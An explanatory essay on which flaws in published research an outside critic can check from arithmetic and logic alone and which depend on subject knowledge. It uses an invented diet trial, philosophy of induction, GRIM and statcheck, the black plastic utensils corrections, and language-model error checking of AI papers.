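# Which methodological flaws an outsider can judge, and which need knowledge of the subject

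## Outside critics and the three claims a critic can make

An outside critic is someone who criticizes a study in a field other than their own, such as a statistician who reviews medical trials. Anyone can verify some of the faults these critics find using only the published report and some arithmetic. Other faults depend on facts about the subject, such as how large an effect could be or how well an instrument works, and a critic who lacks those facts may object to something sound or miss a real flaw. Readers deciding how far to trust an outside critic therefore need to know which kind of objection the critic is making.

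This invented study contains both kinds of flaw. Nutrition researchers randomly assign 80 office workers to two groups of 40. One group eats a high-fibre breakfast every day for eight weeks, while the other eats as before. Everyone fills in a diet questionnaire at the start and end. In the breakfast group, reported intake falls by 180 kilocalories a day, which the team calls statistically significant (meaning it would be unusual if nothing had really changed). In the comparison group it falls by 100 kilocalories, which is not significant. The team concludes that a high-fibre breakfast makes people eat less, and adds that 34 per cent of the 40 people in the breakfast group gave up evening snacks.

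A statistician who has never worked on diet can see that the report's last figure, the one about snacks, is impossible. Thirteen people out of 40 make 32.5 per cent and 14 make 35 per cent, so no whole number of people makes 34. A nutrition scientist may miss that and object to the questionnaires instead, because people report less than they eat, and those who have just spent eight weeks on a healthy breakfast may leave out more than others do. The statistician's objection needs only arithmetic, while the nutrition scientist's depends on how people actually fill in questionnaires, which somebody had to measure.

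Published papers contain faults of both sorts. *A tragedy of errors* (Allison and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 months of finding mistakes in research on obesity and nutrition and trying to get them corrected. The impossible results included p-values (a kind of probability, explained below) greater than 1, and an average height change of about 7 centimetres in adults over eight weeks. A reader who knows nothing about nutrition can reject the p-values, because no probability can exceed 1. Rejecting the height change requires knowing that adults do not grow, since 7 centimetres would be normal growth in newborn babies. This is an easy case because nearly everyone knows that, but it still depends on knowledge about bodies.

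### Fields, experts and outsiders

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) defines trespassers as experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. He defines a field by a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university discipline. For example, how accurately people report their meals could be a field. An expert in a field has enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Degrees and job titles are irrelevant. Experts need not be right either, so Isaac Newton counts as an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken.

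Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, defines experts more loosely, as people who have far greater capacities or far more evidence than non-experts, or both, and are significantly more reliable as a result. Ballantyne's definition is more useful for thinking about criticism because it requires both evidence and skill, and critics often have only one. An outsider is then a critic who lacks the evidence or the skills of experts in the field, whatever the critic's expertise elsewhere. The invented statistician knows how to compare two groups but has not read the earlier trials of dietary fibre or the studies that check questionnaires against better measurements. A dietitian who has read all of them but cannot tell whether the team analysed its data properly also falls short of expertise, for lack of skill.

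Allison and colleagues worked on obesity and nutrition, had training in statistics and experimental design, and picked papers they felt prepared to assess, so they were not outsiders in this sense. They report that they detected most of the errors just by reading the paper. This is good evidence that peer review misses serious mistakes that are visible in the paper itself, but weaker evidence that a reader from another field would have spotted the same ones.

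Ballantyne also distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and thinks it can be proper to investigate even when a confident opinion would not be. The same caution applies to criticism. Before asking whether the statistician may criticise the breakfast study, we need to know exactly what the statistician would be claiming, and explaining that takes a few statistical terms.

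### Five statistical terms

The researchers observed 80 office workers, a *sample* of the wider population they want to know about. Another 80 people, or the same 80 split differently, would have produced somewhat different numbers, so any result is partly luck.

*The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a *p-value* as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 for the breakfast group's fall of 180 kilocalories would mean that, if average reported intake had not really changed and the model were otherwise correct, a change at least that large would appear in about 3 samples in 100. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at or below 0.05. The comparison group's fall of 100 kilocalories has p = 0.22,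 so it is not significant.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the hypothesis of no change is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 3 per cent chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the test bears on all the assumptions behind the calculation together, including the assumption that nobody chose the result for presentation because its p-value was small. When the p-value is low, any of these assumptions may be wrong, and the p-value does not identify which.

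A *confidence interval* gives a range of effect sizes instead of a single verdict. For the breakfast group, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 20 kilocalories to a fall of about 340. These are the sizes that a test at the 0.05 threshold would not reject. If researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, about 95 per cent of them would contain the true value, but that does not mean this particular interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing it.

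Trained people often get these definitions wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians, statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found widespread misunderstanding in every group. The studies differed too much to be pooled into one error rate, and in some of them the answer marked as correct was wrong. Expertise in a subject does not guarantee a sound reading of its statistics, so an outsider with the right skills may be able to catch errors that experts miss, though the review gives no reason to assume that outsiders have those skills.

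A *prior* is what it was reasonable to believe before the study. Suppose researchers test 100 changes to breakfast, and 10 of them really alter how much people eat. A test that detects 80 per cent of the real effects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the changes that do nothing will flag, on average, 8 real effects and 4.5 spurious ones. About 64 per cent of the flagged results are then real. If 50 of the 100 changes work, the same test flags 40 real effects and 2.5 spurious ones, and the share rises to 94 per cent. The statistician can do both calculations, but judging whether 10 or 50 is the better guess takes knowledge of nutrition science.

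*Bias*, finally, is error that pushes results in one direction, so a larger sample does not remove it. Diet questionnaires are a standard example. Researchers can check them with doubly labelled water, which contains marked forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Volunteers drink it, and the rates at which their bodies eliminate the two show how much energy they use. *Association Between Self-Reported Dietary Intake Questionnaires and Objective Measures* (2026) reports figures showing that questionnaires understate intake by 20 to 30 per cent on this test. For somebody who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day, that is a gap of 480 to 720 kilocalories, several times the effect in the breakfast study.

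Such a bias can mislead a whole field. According to Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive equation derived from 6,497 doubly labelled water measurements*, researchers believed for decades that people with obesity ate very little, and inferred that their bodies used unusually little energy. Measurements later showed that their energy use is not low, which no calculation from the questionnaires alone could have established.

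### What the critic asserts

A critic of the breakfast study can make claims of three strengths. An *error claim* is the claim that the report contains a mistake. A *support claim* is the claim that the reported evidence does not support the stated conclusion. A *conclusion claim* is the claim that the conclusion is false.

The statistician's remark about snacks is an error claim, and division is enough to prove it. But the statistician can't tell which part of the sentence is wrong. Two people may have skipped the question, in which case 13 out of 38 does make 34 per cent and the mistake is in the stated group size, or somebody may have mistyped a digit. The conclusion about breakfast does not depend on that sentence.

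A support claim takes a closer reading. The team found a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other, and treated this as proof that the groups differed, but never compared them. The statistician can. The falls differ by 80 kilocalories. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is about 80 in each group, so the standard error of the difference is √(80² + 80²), or about 113. That gives a p-value of about 0.48, meaning that nearly half of all such trials would show a gap at least this wide if the breakfast had no effect. Allison and colleagues found this mistake in at least six articles. They report that in a study of two equal-sized groups, it can raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to as much as 50 per cent.

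To make this objection, the statistician needed both arithmetic and an understanding of what the conclusion asserts and which comparison would bear on it. Knowledge of statistics was enough here, but often it is not. The nutrition scientist's complaint about questionnaires is also a support claim, and it matters only if the two groups misreport differently, since an equal shortfall in both would cancel out of the comparison. Wasserstein and Lazar list what researchers should weigh besides the p-value: the design of the study, the quality of the measurements, the outside evidence for the phenomenon and the validity of the assumptions. Someone who doesn't know nutrition can judge the design fairly well but is poorly equipped to judge the measurements and the outside evidence.

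The conclusion claim would be that a high-fibre breakfast does not make people eat less. Neither objection comes close to showing this, since the team may have reached a true conclusion by a bad argument. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from the high-fibre group eating about 145 kilocalories more to it eating about 305 fewer, so the data are consistent with no effect and with a large one. To call the conclusion false, a critic has to know the other trials, how fibre affects appetite, and whether people make up at lunch for what they skip in the morning.

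Common definitions of error blur these steps. Valdez, Vorland and colleagues (2020), in *Improving open and rigorous science*, quote a definition under which errors are "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect". *Development of a checklist to detect errors in meta-analyses in systematic reviews* gives the fuller wording, which includes both mathematical mistakes and statements that the data do not support as examples. Grouping the two suits people who want to clean up the literature, since both need fixing, but an outsider who has shown a mathematical mistake may seem to have also shown that a conclusion is unsupported.

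In practice, researchers often keep the claims separate. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects statements by researchers who had lost confidence in their own findings. Five reported methodological errors, such as a programming mistake. Four reported invalid inferences, and in some of these the article had claimed something more general than the results showed. Journals make a related distinction. The criteria in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* prescribe a correction for a small error that does not affect the conclusions, and list clear evidence of unreliable findings among the grounds for retraction. Even a retraction on that ground withdraws the evidence but does not declare the opposite conclusion true.

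*Statistical heartburn* (2017), a real case from food research, shows the same restraint. It re-analysed four articles about diners at an all-you-can-eat buffet and found about 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities, including impossible sample sizes and averages. It said that these problems make it difficult to have confidence in the conclusions, which is a support claim based on many error claims. It did not say that the conclusions were false, and numerical errors alone, however many, would not have justified saying so.

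### Two kinds of critique

The three claims concern what a critic asserts. Objections also differ in what a critic needs to know to check them. A *content-neutral critique* is an objection that a critic can check from the report and from logic, arithmetic or probability, without knowledge of the subject. A *domain-dependent critique* is an objection whose truth or weight depends on facts about the subject, such as plausible effect sizes, how a measure works or what causes what. These are working definitions, which later sections test on real cases. It is open to dispute whether any objection is wholly free of knowledge of the subject.

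The word "weight" matters in the definition of a domain-dependent critique. Anyone can see that the breakfast study relied on questionnaires, but only someone who knows how inaccurate questionnaire answers are, and for which people, can tell whether that invalidates the result or only makes it less precise.

The kinds of critique do not correspond exactly to the kinds of claim. A critic who points out the missing comparison between the groups makes a support claim by content-neutral means. A critic who objects to the adults who grew 7 centimetres makes an error claim that depends on knowledge of the domain, though only on knowledge that everyone has. Content-neutral criticism is least able to establish conclusion claims. It can show that a set of statements cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. Ballantyne remarks that Socrates may have been able to draw contradictions out of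 the leading men of Athens without any expertise in their subjects.

An outsider can also make a *conditional critique*, which has the form "if the data are as described, this result cannot be right", and leave those who know to check the condition. For example, if all 40 people answered the question about snacks, then 34 per cent is impossible, but the team would have to confirm that all 40 answered. Ballantyne counts such conditional statements as part of the speaker's own field, because the speaker does not claim to know that the condition holds.

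## Whether any critique is free of knowledge of the subject

The statistician's objection to the snack figure depends on division and on knowing that people come in whole numbers, since 34 per cent of 40 litres of milk would raise no difficulty. To find out whether any critique is free of knowledge of the subject, we can turn the working definition into a test by asking what a critic would have to know to establish the objection to someone who doubted it.

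### A scale of required knowledge

The possible answers can be roughly ordered by how much the critic needs beyond the published paper. The objections in this table are invented, and some may be wrong.

| What the critic must know | An objection to a study like the breakfast trial |
|---|---|
| The report alone | A p-value of 1.2 is impossible |
| How the team gathered the data | The team put colleagues who eat together in the same group, so their answers are not independent |
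| What the measure records | The questionnaire leaves out drinks, so someone who swaps a biscuit for a sugary coffee seems to eat less |
| What sizes are plausible | One bowl of bran could not cut intake by 180 kilocalories a day |
| What mechanism is at work | Fibre delays hunger for only a few hours, so it cannot explain fewer evening snacks |

Each objection belongs in the lowest row of the table whose knowledge it requires. A critic can often learn how a team gathered its data by reading the protocol or asking the team, without learning any nutrition science. Judging what size of effect is plausible requires familiarity with earlier trials. The order is only rough, because someone who knows how fibre works can also guess how much difference it might make. It also doesn't reflect how rare the knowledge is. Nearly everyone can object to a finding that adults grew 7 centimetres, although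 that objection depends on knowing what effect sizes are plausible.

The table's only clear dividing line comes after the objection to the p-value at the top, which holds whatever the study is about. The GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for a given number of whole-number answers, relies on knowing that the answers were whole numbers, which the report usually states. The many critiques below it, in the middle of the table, require more and more information that the report may not contain.

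### Toulmin's case for a real distinction

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), gave a reason to think that the difference here is one of kind and not just of degree. He modelled arguments on court cases. Someone makes a claim and supports it with facts, which Toulmin calls data. A challenger can accept the data and still ask how they lead to the claim. The answer is a *warrant*, a general rule that permits the step. For example, the warrant that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject permits the step from "Harry was born in Bermuda" to "Harry is a British subject."

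Toulmin thought that this pattern was the same in every field, or *field-invariant*. Pineau (2013) explains in *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism* that the force of words such as "cannot" is also field-invariant, because "cannot" always rules something out. But the grounds for ruling something out are *field-dependent*, so an astronomer and a barrister use "cannot" for different reasons. The grounds for accepting a warrant also depend on the field.

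The argument's premises are that arguments in all fields have the same parts and that the standards for judging those parts differ between fields. If both are true, an outsider can notice that a step lacks a warrant and ask for one, but needs knowledge of the field to tell whether the warrant is good.

Pineau reports that Toulmin thought every standard people use in practice to judge an argument depends on the argument's field. Toulmin also complained that logicians used standards suited to mathematics to condemn sound arguments in other fields. This complaint would apply to a critic who demanded that eight weeks of diet data prove a conclusion with certainty, but it hardly applies to one who checks a percentage, because a team that reports a percentage has already chosen to use arithmetic.

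Toulmin's own examples allow for such checks. Anyone who understands colour words can accept his warrant that if anything is red, it will not also be black, and content-neutral critique uses warrants of this kind. His warrant that a Swede can almost certainly be taken not to be a Roman Catholic is different, because it depends on facts about religion in Sweden.

Bermejo-Luque (2004), in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, argues that one standard applies in every field: the reason and the step from the reason to the claim (the warrant) must both be true, or at least highly plausible. On this view, people in a field know better than outsiders which reasons and warrants are true. Pineau objects to a later version of this view, arguing that a field sets the standards when it decides which warrants count as true.

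For the sciences, Bermejo-Luque's interpretation seems better. Researchers who trusted diet questionnaires were wrong about how much people with obesity ate, and they could not have been wrong if their acceptance of the questionnaires had settled whether they were reliable. Pineau himself concludes that Toulmin's version leads to an unacceptable relativism. On Bermejo-Luque's interpretation, the outsider lacks information, which is a more ordinary problem than being subject to foreign standards, and reading or asking can sometimes fix it.

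### Norton's case against

The philosopher of science John Norton poses a harder challenge. Much scientific reasoning is *inductive*, meaning that it goes beyond the cases observed. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inductive inferences: "Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do." The two have the same form, yet chemists rely on inferences like the one about bismuth after measuring a few samples, while the one about wax is fragile. This is because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

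Norton generalises from cases like this. His argument has three premises:

- A good inductive inference gets its licence either from a universal rule about its form or from facts about its subject.
- Rules general enough to hold everywhere fail to separate good inferences from bad ones.
- Any repair that makes such a rule work brings in facts that hold only in some domains.

It follows that facts license all inductive inferences, or in Norton's slogan, "All induction is local." To illustrate the third premise, suppose we limit the rule to uniform collections of things. Norton argues that unless we can mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, "uniform" will only mean "such that the rule works".

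This is awkward for outside critics, because a support claim is usually a judgement about an inductive inference. A critic who told the chemist with a handful of bismuth samples that the sample was too small would be wrong, even though the objection sounds like one anyone could make to any study. Complaints that a curve is too complicated have the same weakness, because what counts as simple depends on what the data describe. People tend to prefer a straight line to a more elaborate curve that fits the data about equally well, because the line seems simpler. But Norton points out that for a process of growth we would rightly prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fitted as well, although the exponential, written as a polynomial, has infinitely many terms.

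Norton's argument does not apply to deduction, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. He contrasts the long disagreement over induction with the security of deductive logic, where Aristotle's syllogisms are still models of good reasoning. The objection to a p-value of 1.2 is deductive, so it does not depend on what we know about bismuth or any other subject.

Defenders of universal rules can also deny the second premise. Norton supports it with a survey of three families of theories but grants that he cannot address every system, so the premise is well supported but not proved. The strongest candidate for a universal rule is probability theory, used to update beliefs as evidence arrives. Norton replies that it yields very little until someone supplies the numbers. Suppose we think it 50 per cent likely that all swans are white, and then see a white one. If 90 per cent of swans would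 be white even if the generalisation were false, our confidence should rise only to about 53 per cent. If the figure were 10 per cent, it should rise to about 91 per cent. The rule is the same in both calculations, so the difference between the results comes from facts about swans. A defender can accept this and reply that an outsider can still check the calculation, while people who know birds supply the inputs.

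The premises also leave open which facts a critic needs. Norton says that in a controlled trial, facts about the random assignment of participants justify crediting the treatment with a difference. Those are facts about the study, and they would justify the same inference in a trial of fertiliser. The statistician who objected that the breakfast team never compared its two groups was relying on random assignment and on people answering independently of each other. So the objection belongs one row further down the table than it first seemed to, among those that depend on how the team gathered its data, though it still requires no knowledge of fibre.

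### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman's argument about induction is older than Norton's and needs only one invented word. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman considers David Hume's account of prediction, which is meant to explain why we make one prediction rather than another. On Hume's account, repeated experience forms a habit of expecting one kind of event to follow another. But any set of past observations fits many regularities, and these lead to different predictions.

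Something is *grue* if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. If form alone decided what evidence confirms, these observations would support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But "all emeralds are grue" implies that emeralds not examined before T are blue, and hardly anyone thinks we should expect that. Form alone therefore does not decide what the evidence confirms. Becker (1977) generalises Goodman's examples in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, arguing that without some criterion for which generalisations are lawlike, any data would "confirm" any prediction.

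The premise to deny is that "green" and "grue" are on a par. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers whether the fault in "grue" is that it refers to a time, that we define it from other colour words, or that it names an unnatural property. The first two objections apply equally to "green" if we start from different words. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Then "green" means grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find that "green" refers to a time and is defined from other colour words. The third objection is more promising. W. V. Quine used it when he said that green is a natural kind term and grue is not. Norton answers that we have no universal account of natural kinds, and in practice find them by looking at the central terms of current scientific theories. An outsider who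 uses Quine's reply therefore relies on knowledge of the subject.

A defender of formal rules could instead accept the odd result. Under Carl Hempel's formal theory of confirmation, a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black, because it is a non-black thing that is not a raven. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, argues that grue is no more of a problem for Hempel's theory than this older puzzle is. If so, anyone who accepts the raven result has less reason to worry about grue, but a critic still needs some way to tell strong support from negligible support.

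Nutrition scientists don't propose theories with categories like grue, but ordinary studies also involve a choice of category. The 80 participants were office workers, but they were also adults, city dwellers and people willing to join a diet trial. A statistician cannot work out from the numbers which of these groups the result extends to. Anyone can object that the team studied only office workers, but how much that matters depends on whether desk work changes how people respond to fibre.

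### What conditional critique can save

Someone could grant nearly all of this and reply that the critic can leave the facts to others. The critic can say, "If the team assigned people at random, if they answered independently and if the usual model for averages holds, then a gap this wide would appear by chance in nearly half of such trials." The conditions contain all the facts, and the rest is mathematics. Norton mentions a similar device, demonstrative induction, which recasts an inductive inference as a deductive one with unstated premises. Neither his theory nor the grue problem gives a reason to reject the resulting deduction.

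Two footnotes in Ballantyne support this reply, though cautiously. In one, he writes that recognising an inconsistent set of statements "may not require any trespassing". The "may" is needed because a critic has to know what the statements mean. Someone who found two melting points for pure sulfur in a chemistry handbook might report a contradiction, but as Norton notes, sulfur has several forms that melt at different temperatures. In the other, Ballantyne places conditional assertions within the expert's own field, but only "for present purposes", as a working assumption he does not defend.

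Ballantyne also gives a reason for doubt. Some questions are *hybridized*, meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. An expert may try to answer only a narrower question. For example, philosophers might stop asking whether humans are free, which involves neuroscience, and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism. He replies that even the narrower question draws on experiments about people's intuitions and on work about laws of nature.

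A conditional critique can also depend on knowledge of the subject. One example is "if both groups under-report equally, the errors cancel out". If everyone leaves out 500 kilocalories a day before and after the trial, the reported gap of 80 kilocalories between the groups is correct. If everyone leaves out 25 per cent of what they eat, the true gap is about 107 kilocalories. The errors therefore cancel out if "equally" means by the same amount, but not if it means by the same proportion, and the statistician needs to know how people misreport to choose the right meaning.

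A critic may be able to conclude little even from a sound conditional. If the snack figure is certain to be wrong when all 40 people answered, the probability that it is wrong is at least the probability that they all answered. A critic who knows that everyone answers in nine out of ten such studies, and has no reason to think this one unusual, can be at least 90 per cent confident of a mistake. A critic who has no idea how often people skip questions cannot give a useful probability. True conditionals are also easy to come up with. "If the participants made up their answers, the study is worthless" applies to every questionnaire study, and a critic needs some knowledge of the participants or the questionnaire to decide whether to take it seriously in a particular case.

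A critique that depends on a condition loses much less force when the researchers have asserted that condition themselves. If the breakfast team wrote that all 40 people answered, the critic does not have to find out whether they did. The team has made statements that cannot all be true and will have to withdraw at least one, probably after a few minutes with the original data. But the team never said that the two groups misreport to the same degree. Somebody would have to measure energy use in both groups, for instance with doubly labelled water, before the statistician could tell whether the objection is fatal or trivial.

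## Arithmetic and logical impossibilities

Critics have developed standard tests from the kind of reasoning that showed the breakfast study's snack figure was impossible. A computer can run some of these tests on thousands of papers. The calculations are reliable, but each test assumes something about where the numbers came from, and a critic who gets that assumption wrong will accuse people of mistakes they did not make.

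### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) applies this reasoning to averages. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity is the smallest possible step between two averages. The paper's example is a spoof experiment in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. Their average rating is supposedly 5.19.

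Every rating is a whole number, so the 28 ratings must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. Those totals give averages that round to 5.18 and 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings gives 5.19.

If each student answered three questions about pigs, and the researchers averaged those answers to get the student's score, the overall average would come from 84 whole-number answers. It would then be a multiple of 1/84, which makes 5.19 possible.

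| Answers behind the average | Possible totals near 5.19 | Averages after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (one question each) | 145, 146 | 5.18, 5.21 |
| 84 (three questions each) | 435, 436, 437 | 5.18, 5.19, 5.20 |

The critic therefore needs to know how many whole-number answers went into the average. Researchers usually report this, but sometimes the critic has to guess. In one study that Brown and Heathers checked, people stood 13 feet from a live tarantula and estimated the distance in inches. The two critics thought it unlikely that anyone had answered with a fraction of an inch, though they admitted they would need the data to be sure. But when people could offer a partner up to five dollars, Brown and Heathers thought somebody might well have offered $1.50.

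The test gets weaker as groups get larger. An average printed to two decimal places has 100 possible endings, but a group of 28 can produce only 28 of them, so a random typing error in the decimals has about a 72 per cent chance of creating an impossible average. With 75 people the chance is 25 per cent, and with 100 or more every ending is possible. Extra questions have the same effect as extra people, so the test usually can't check a five-question scale that 25 people answered.

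Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. In 36 of these, at least one average seemed impossible, and 16 contained several such averages. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. Eight teams sent data, and a ninth author checked the figures for them.

All nine articles contained reporting errors, but often the average was right and only the number of participants was wrong, for example because people left out of the analysis were still counted in the text. In one article, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, so the average of one group was included as a data point in the other. Two articles needed extensive corrections, but some of the errors in the others did not affect the results.

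One set of flags was a false alarm because Brown and Heathers had mistaken a scale that averaged several questions for a single question, although the article had described it correctly. If the inventors of the test can misread a methods section, other users probably will too. The score of nine out of nine also doesn't mean that the test is nearly always right, because they never requested data for the 15 articles with only minor problems, where a false alarm could more easily explain everything they had found.

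### Statcheck and the dispute over false alarms

A p-value can also contradict the numbers printed next to it. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect, followed by the degrees of freedom, which depend largely on the sample size, and the p-value. For common tests, the first two numbers determine the third, so a reader can recompute the p-value.

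*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) introduced and tested statcheck, a free program that checks reported p-values automatically. It searches an article for results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recomputes each p-value and flags any that do not match. It allows for rounding. For example, a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a report of "p < .05". But the 2.0 may be rounded down from 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so the program does not flag the result.

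Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on eight psychology journals and extracted about 258,000 results from 16,695 articles. Half of these articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value. In one article in eight, an inconsistency moved a result across the 0.05 threshold.

Critics objected that many flagged results are correct. Researchers often have to adjust their p-values because they run several tests or because their data violate an assumption of the test. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) gives the example of a paper he co-wrote, which used a standard correction for experiments that measure the same people repeatedly. The correction reduces the degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value, but authors customarily print the corrected p-value beside the original degrees of freedom. For one test, the paper reported a p-value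 of 0.017, while statcheck computed 0.003. Statcheck flagged 18 of the 86 results it could read in the paper, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. Schmidt also noted that a team that forgot the correction would have passed, because its printed numbers would have matched.

Nuijten and colleagues acknowledged this limitation from the start but thought it unimportant, because only 0.3 per cent of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6 per cent of the roughly 800 papers on his own computer. In a follow-up, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but found that corrections did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies.

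Statcheck's accuracy is also disputed. Its creators report that it flags at least 85.3 per cent of inconsistent results and leaves at least 96 per cent of consistent ones unflagged. Using their data, Schmidt calculated that it catches only 51.8 per cent of inconsistencies and that only 60.4 per cent of its flags are correct.

Both sets of figures can be correct. The program could not read 435 of the 1,120 results in the sample. It flagged 48 of the rest, 29 rightly and 19 wrongly. The creators' lower figure fits if the program missed 5 inconsistencies among the results that it read, since 29 out of 34 is 85.3 per cent. Schmidt's figure fits if there were about 22 more inconsistencies among the results that it could not read, since 29 out of 56 is 51.8 per cent. The program wrongly flagged only about 3 per cent of the consistent results that it read, but there were so many of these that they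 accounted for 19 of the 48 flags.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings of text. It missed results in which a semicolon replaced a comma, and it missed a p-value of 3.45, which anyone who knows what a p-value is would reject at once. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors, which seems too harsh. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that adopted the program with two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the two that adopted it. The journals were not assigned at random, so the program may not explain the whole difference, but a false alarm before publication takes only a few minutes of an author's time.

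Public criticism is riskier. In 2016, the statcheck project was posting its reports on PubPeer, which Schmidt says was known for revealing data forgery. Each report warned that someone had to check the results by hand. That check requires knowledge of statistics and a careful reading of the methods section, but little or no knowledge of psychology.

### Black plastic utensils

In 2024, Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, some of which contain plastic from recycled electronics. They estimated that people who cook with contaminated utensils take in 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day of a flame retardant called BDE-209. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to harm anyone, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. They calculated this as 42,000 nanograms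 for a 60-kilogram adult, so the estimated intake seemed to be 83 per cent of the reference dose. But 60 times 7,000 is 420,000, so the correct share is about 8 per cent.

Joe Schwarcz used his McGill University article *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* to point out the mistake, and RNZ (2024) reported that New Zealand's food safety agency had also spotted it and told the journal. Schwarcz and the agency know a good deal about chemicals in food, but checking 60 times 7,000 does not require that knowledge.

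Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, corrected the figure and apologised. They now described the intake as an order of magnitude below the reference dose, rather than approaching it, and added that the error "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". Liu explained in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* that the comparison was meant as context and was not a key finding. The main conclusion, that recycling carries flame retardants into products that do not need them, came from chemical measurements and does not depend on the multiplication. But anyone deciding whether to throw out a spatula wants to know about the dose, and the correction changed that answer a great deal.

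The estimate of 34,700 nanograms was also wrong, but seeing why took knowledge of the measurements. It relied on a formula from other researchers' experiments, in which pieces of black plastic were put in hot cooking oil. Mark Jones, an industrial chemist, objected that Liu and her co-authors had applied the formula to goods that never touch hot oil. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) admitted in a second correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, that they had misinterpreted the formula. They left out some items, including two vegetable peelers, and reduced the estimate to 7,900 nanograms, less than 2 per cent of the reference dose. They again kept their conclusions, and pointed out that the agency does not treat a reference dose as a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable exposure.

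Jones was not satisfied and argued in a letter to the journal that the errors called for rewritten conclusions, "if not a retraction" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction*). In *A Failed Quest*, his account of the dispute, he objects that the new estimate comes from the utensils' handles, which do not normally go into the oil. An outsider can follow this argument but would have trouble assessing it, because it depends on how the laboratory took its samples and how people cook. The authors themselves wrote that nobody knows whether handles touch hot oil.

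A reader can check another of Jones's objections without knowing any chemistry. The authors described the figure of 34,700 as a median for kitchen utensils, but Jones claims it was the mean for all 20 products they had analysed in detail, including toys and hair accessories. He says the authors deny this. A reader with the table of measurements could calculate both figures to find out who is right.

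### Searching for errors with language models

Critics checking AI research by hand have found impossibilities such as unsolvable puzzles in an AI test and implausibly narrow confidence intervals in a scaling law (a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data). Few papers get such close attention. Language models can read far more papers than people can, and can look for many kinds of error at once.

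*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two major AI conferences and a journal. The model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and invalid steps in proofs, then reviewed the list to remove false alarms. The researchers told it to ignore matters of judgement such as novelty and experimental design. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers.

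The team checked all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2 per cent). To measure how many errors the system misses, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60 per cent. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers.

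If the two rates held everywhere, the average AI paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, of which the system would find 3.9. This is a rough guess, because the team measured precision on papers in which the system had already flagged something potentially serious, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.

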